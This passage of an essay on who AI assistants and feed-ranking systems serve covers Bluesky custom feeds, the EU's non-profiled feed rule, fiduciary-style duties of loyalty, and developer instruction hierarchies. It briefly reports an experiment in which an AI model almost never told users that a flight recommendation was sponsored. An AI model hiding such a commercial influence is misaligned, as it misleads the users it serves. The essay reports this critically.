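In 2020 a Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed "middleware", independent services that would filter or rank posts on large social networks. Someone who disliked Facebook's ranking could then choose another and still see her friends' posts.

Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, partly works this way. Anyone can run a service that creates a custom feed by selecting public posts, such as every post about birds or the ones a user's friends like most. When someone opens the feed, the service sends Bluesky's app an ordered list of post identifiers, and the app fetches and displays the posts.

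This works well because the posts are public. An outside ranker for Facebook would have to read posts that a user's friends had shared only with their friends and never agreed to let it see. It would also need money. Using a language model to score 500 posts of 100 tokens each, ten times a day, would take 15 million tokens a month, which would cost $1.50 at 10 cents per million. The amount is small, but people are not used to paying for ranking, and a service that sold advertising instead would have the same reasons as Facebook to pursue engagement.

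The EU has required a more modest choice since 2023. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling, but they don't have to make it the default. The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom complained that Meta's apps kept switching back to the profiled feed. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the other option easier for Dutch users to reach and to remember their choice.

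Some platforms now accept requests in plain language. In early 2026, Meta's Threads began letting some users change their feeds for three days by writing a post that starts with "Dear Algo" and says what they want to see more or less of. This is much easier than muting accounts one by one. Users can change the topics they see, but Meta still decides what the ranking optimizes for, so a user who asks for more cycling may get the cycling posts most likely to start an argument.

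Platforms publish little about how many people use these options. Bluesky has many thousands of custom feeds, but that doesn't show how many people read them. About a quarter of the participants in the 2023 experiment on X already used the chronological feed. X makes that feed easy to find, so the share would probably be lower for an option hidden in the settings. A later experiment on X showed that a browser extension can rerank a feed without the platform's help, but an extension won't work in the platform's phone app.

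### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers and trustees have to put their clients' interests ahead of their own, and several scholars would impose a similar duty on technology companies. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in 2016 that companies that hold sensitive data should be "information fiduciaries", because users depend on them and can't easily check what they do. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog later proposed a duty of loyalty for privacy law. Anthony Aguirre and colleagues applied the idea to AI in their 2020 paper *AI Loyalty*.

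For an assistant, the duty could forbid taking payment to recommend one tent over another, or training the model to prolong conversations against the user's interests. A label would protect users much less, as the e-book experiment suggested.

Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that directors already owe duties to their company and its shareholders. They argued that a company that earns its money from advertising can't easily put users first as well. A law could give priority to the duty to users, but that would probably rule out some of the advertising that pays for free assistants. Companies might then start charging people who can't afford to pay, or offer them a worse model.

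A duty of loyalty would also be hard to enforce because users rarely know what an assistant would have recommended without commercial influence, whereas a client can complain that her lawyer secretly took money from the other side. Regulators would do better to police the arrangements that create conflicts of interest, such as commissions and training rewards, than to judge individual answers.

An agent's loyalty to its user also needs limits. An agent could serve its user well by booking tables at five restaurants and cancelling four at the last minute, which would be unfair to the restaurants. An airline's customer-service assistant can't be fully loyal to both the airline and a passenger who wants a refund. The duty therefore makes most sense for assistants that companies present as the user's own. An airline's assistant could openly act for the airline, as long as it didn't deceive the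 passenger.

### Whose instructions prevail?

AI developers have already written rules for such conflicts. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, puts OpenAI's rules first, then the instructions of the business that builds a product on the model, then the user's. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, generally gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to the business customer, then to the user, but says this order isn't strict.

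An assistant that puts the user's instructions last can still serve her interests. A bank can reasonably stop its assistant from discussing films, even if a customer would like to. The limits on what a business can make the assistant do matter more. Under Anthropic's constitution, a business may restrict Claude but may not turn it against the people it is talking to. Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere, and it shouldn't manipulate them against their own interests.

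Both documents also limit the developer's commercial influence. OpenAI's tells the model not to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal of its own, and Anthropic's tells Claude to give the company's interests no special weight when it offers advice. These commitments are useful because outsiders can compare them with the models' behaviour. But the companies wrote the rules and can change them, and users can't enforce them the way a client can enforce a lawyer's duties.

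The models' behaviour can also fall short. In the flight-booking experiment, Claude 4.5 Opus almost never disclosed the sponsorship. A business instruction to favour certain airlines falls between restricting an assistant and turning it against the customer, and users most need a clear rule for such cases.

### Three assistants and the four tests

The table applies the four tests of whom a system serves to three typical arrangements.

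| Test | Free hosted assistant | Paid hosted assistant | Local open-weight agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the profile? | The developer | The developer | The user |
| Who sets the objective? | The developer, with some choices for the user | The developer, with some choices for the user | The user gives the instructions, but the developer trained the model |
| Who pays? | Advertisers or investors | The user or her employer | The user pays for the computer and the developer paid for the training |
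| Who can inspect or replace it? | The user can switch but can't see how the developer trained or instructed it | The same | The user can read its instructions and stored data and change the model |

Paying for an assistant changes only one of the four answers. It removes one reason for the developer to favour advertisers, but the developer still holds the subscriber's profile and trains the model, and may still want her to come back more often than is good for her.

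The local agent does best on all four tests, though it isn't independent of its developer. If the developer trained it to favour a brand, the user couldn't find the preference by reading the billions of numbers that make up the model. She would have to test its answers or compare them with another model's. She also has to install updates and protect the agent from malicious web pages, which a hosted service would do for her. Most people never took the trouble to set up RSS, which was much simpler than running a local agent.

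A user could also keep her profile on her own computer and send a hosted model only the parts it needs for each task. A profile for a language model can be a page of ordinary sentences, which she can read, correct and give to a different assistant, whereas the numbers in a matrix-factorisation profile mean nothing outside the system that produced them. This arrangement is closer to what Maes wanted than the browser profiles of the 1990s were, although the hosted model still receives whatever she sends it.

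Even an agent that keeps everything on her computer needs information from elsewhere. If she asks it for a tent and it searches Google, it can ignore the advertisements and reorder the results, but it is still choosing from the pages Google returned. If it tries to compare prices on Amazon, it may get the same pop-up as Muse.
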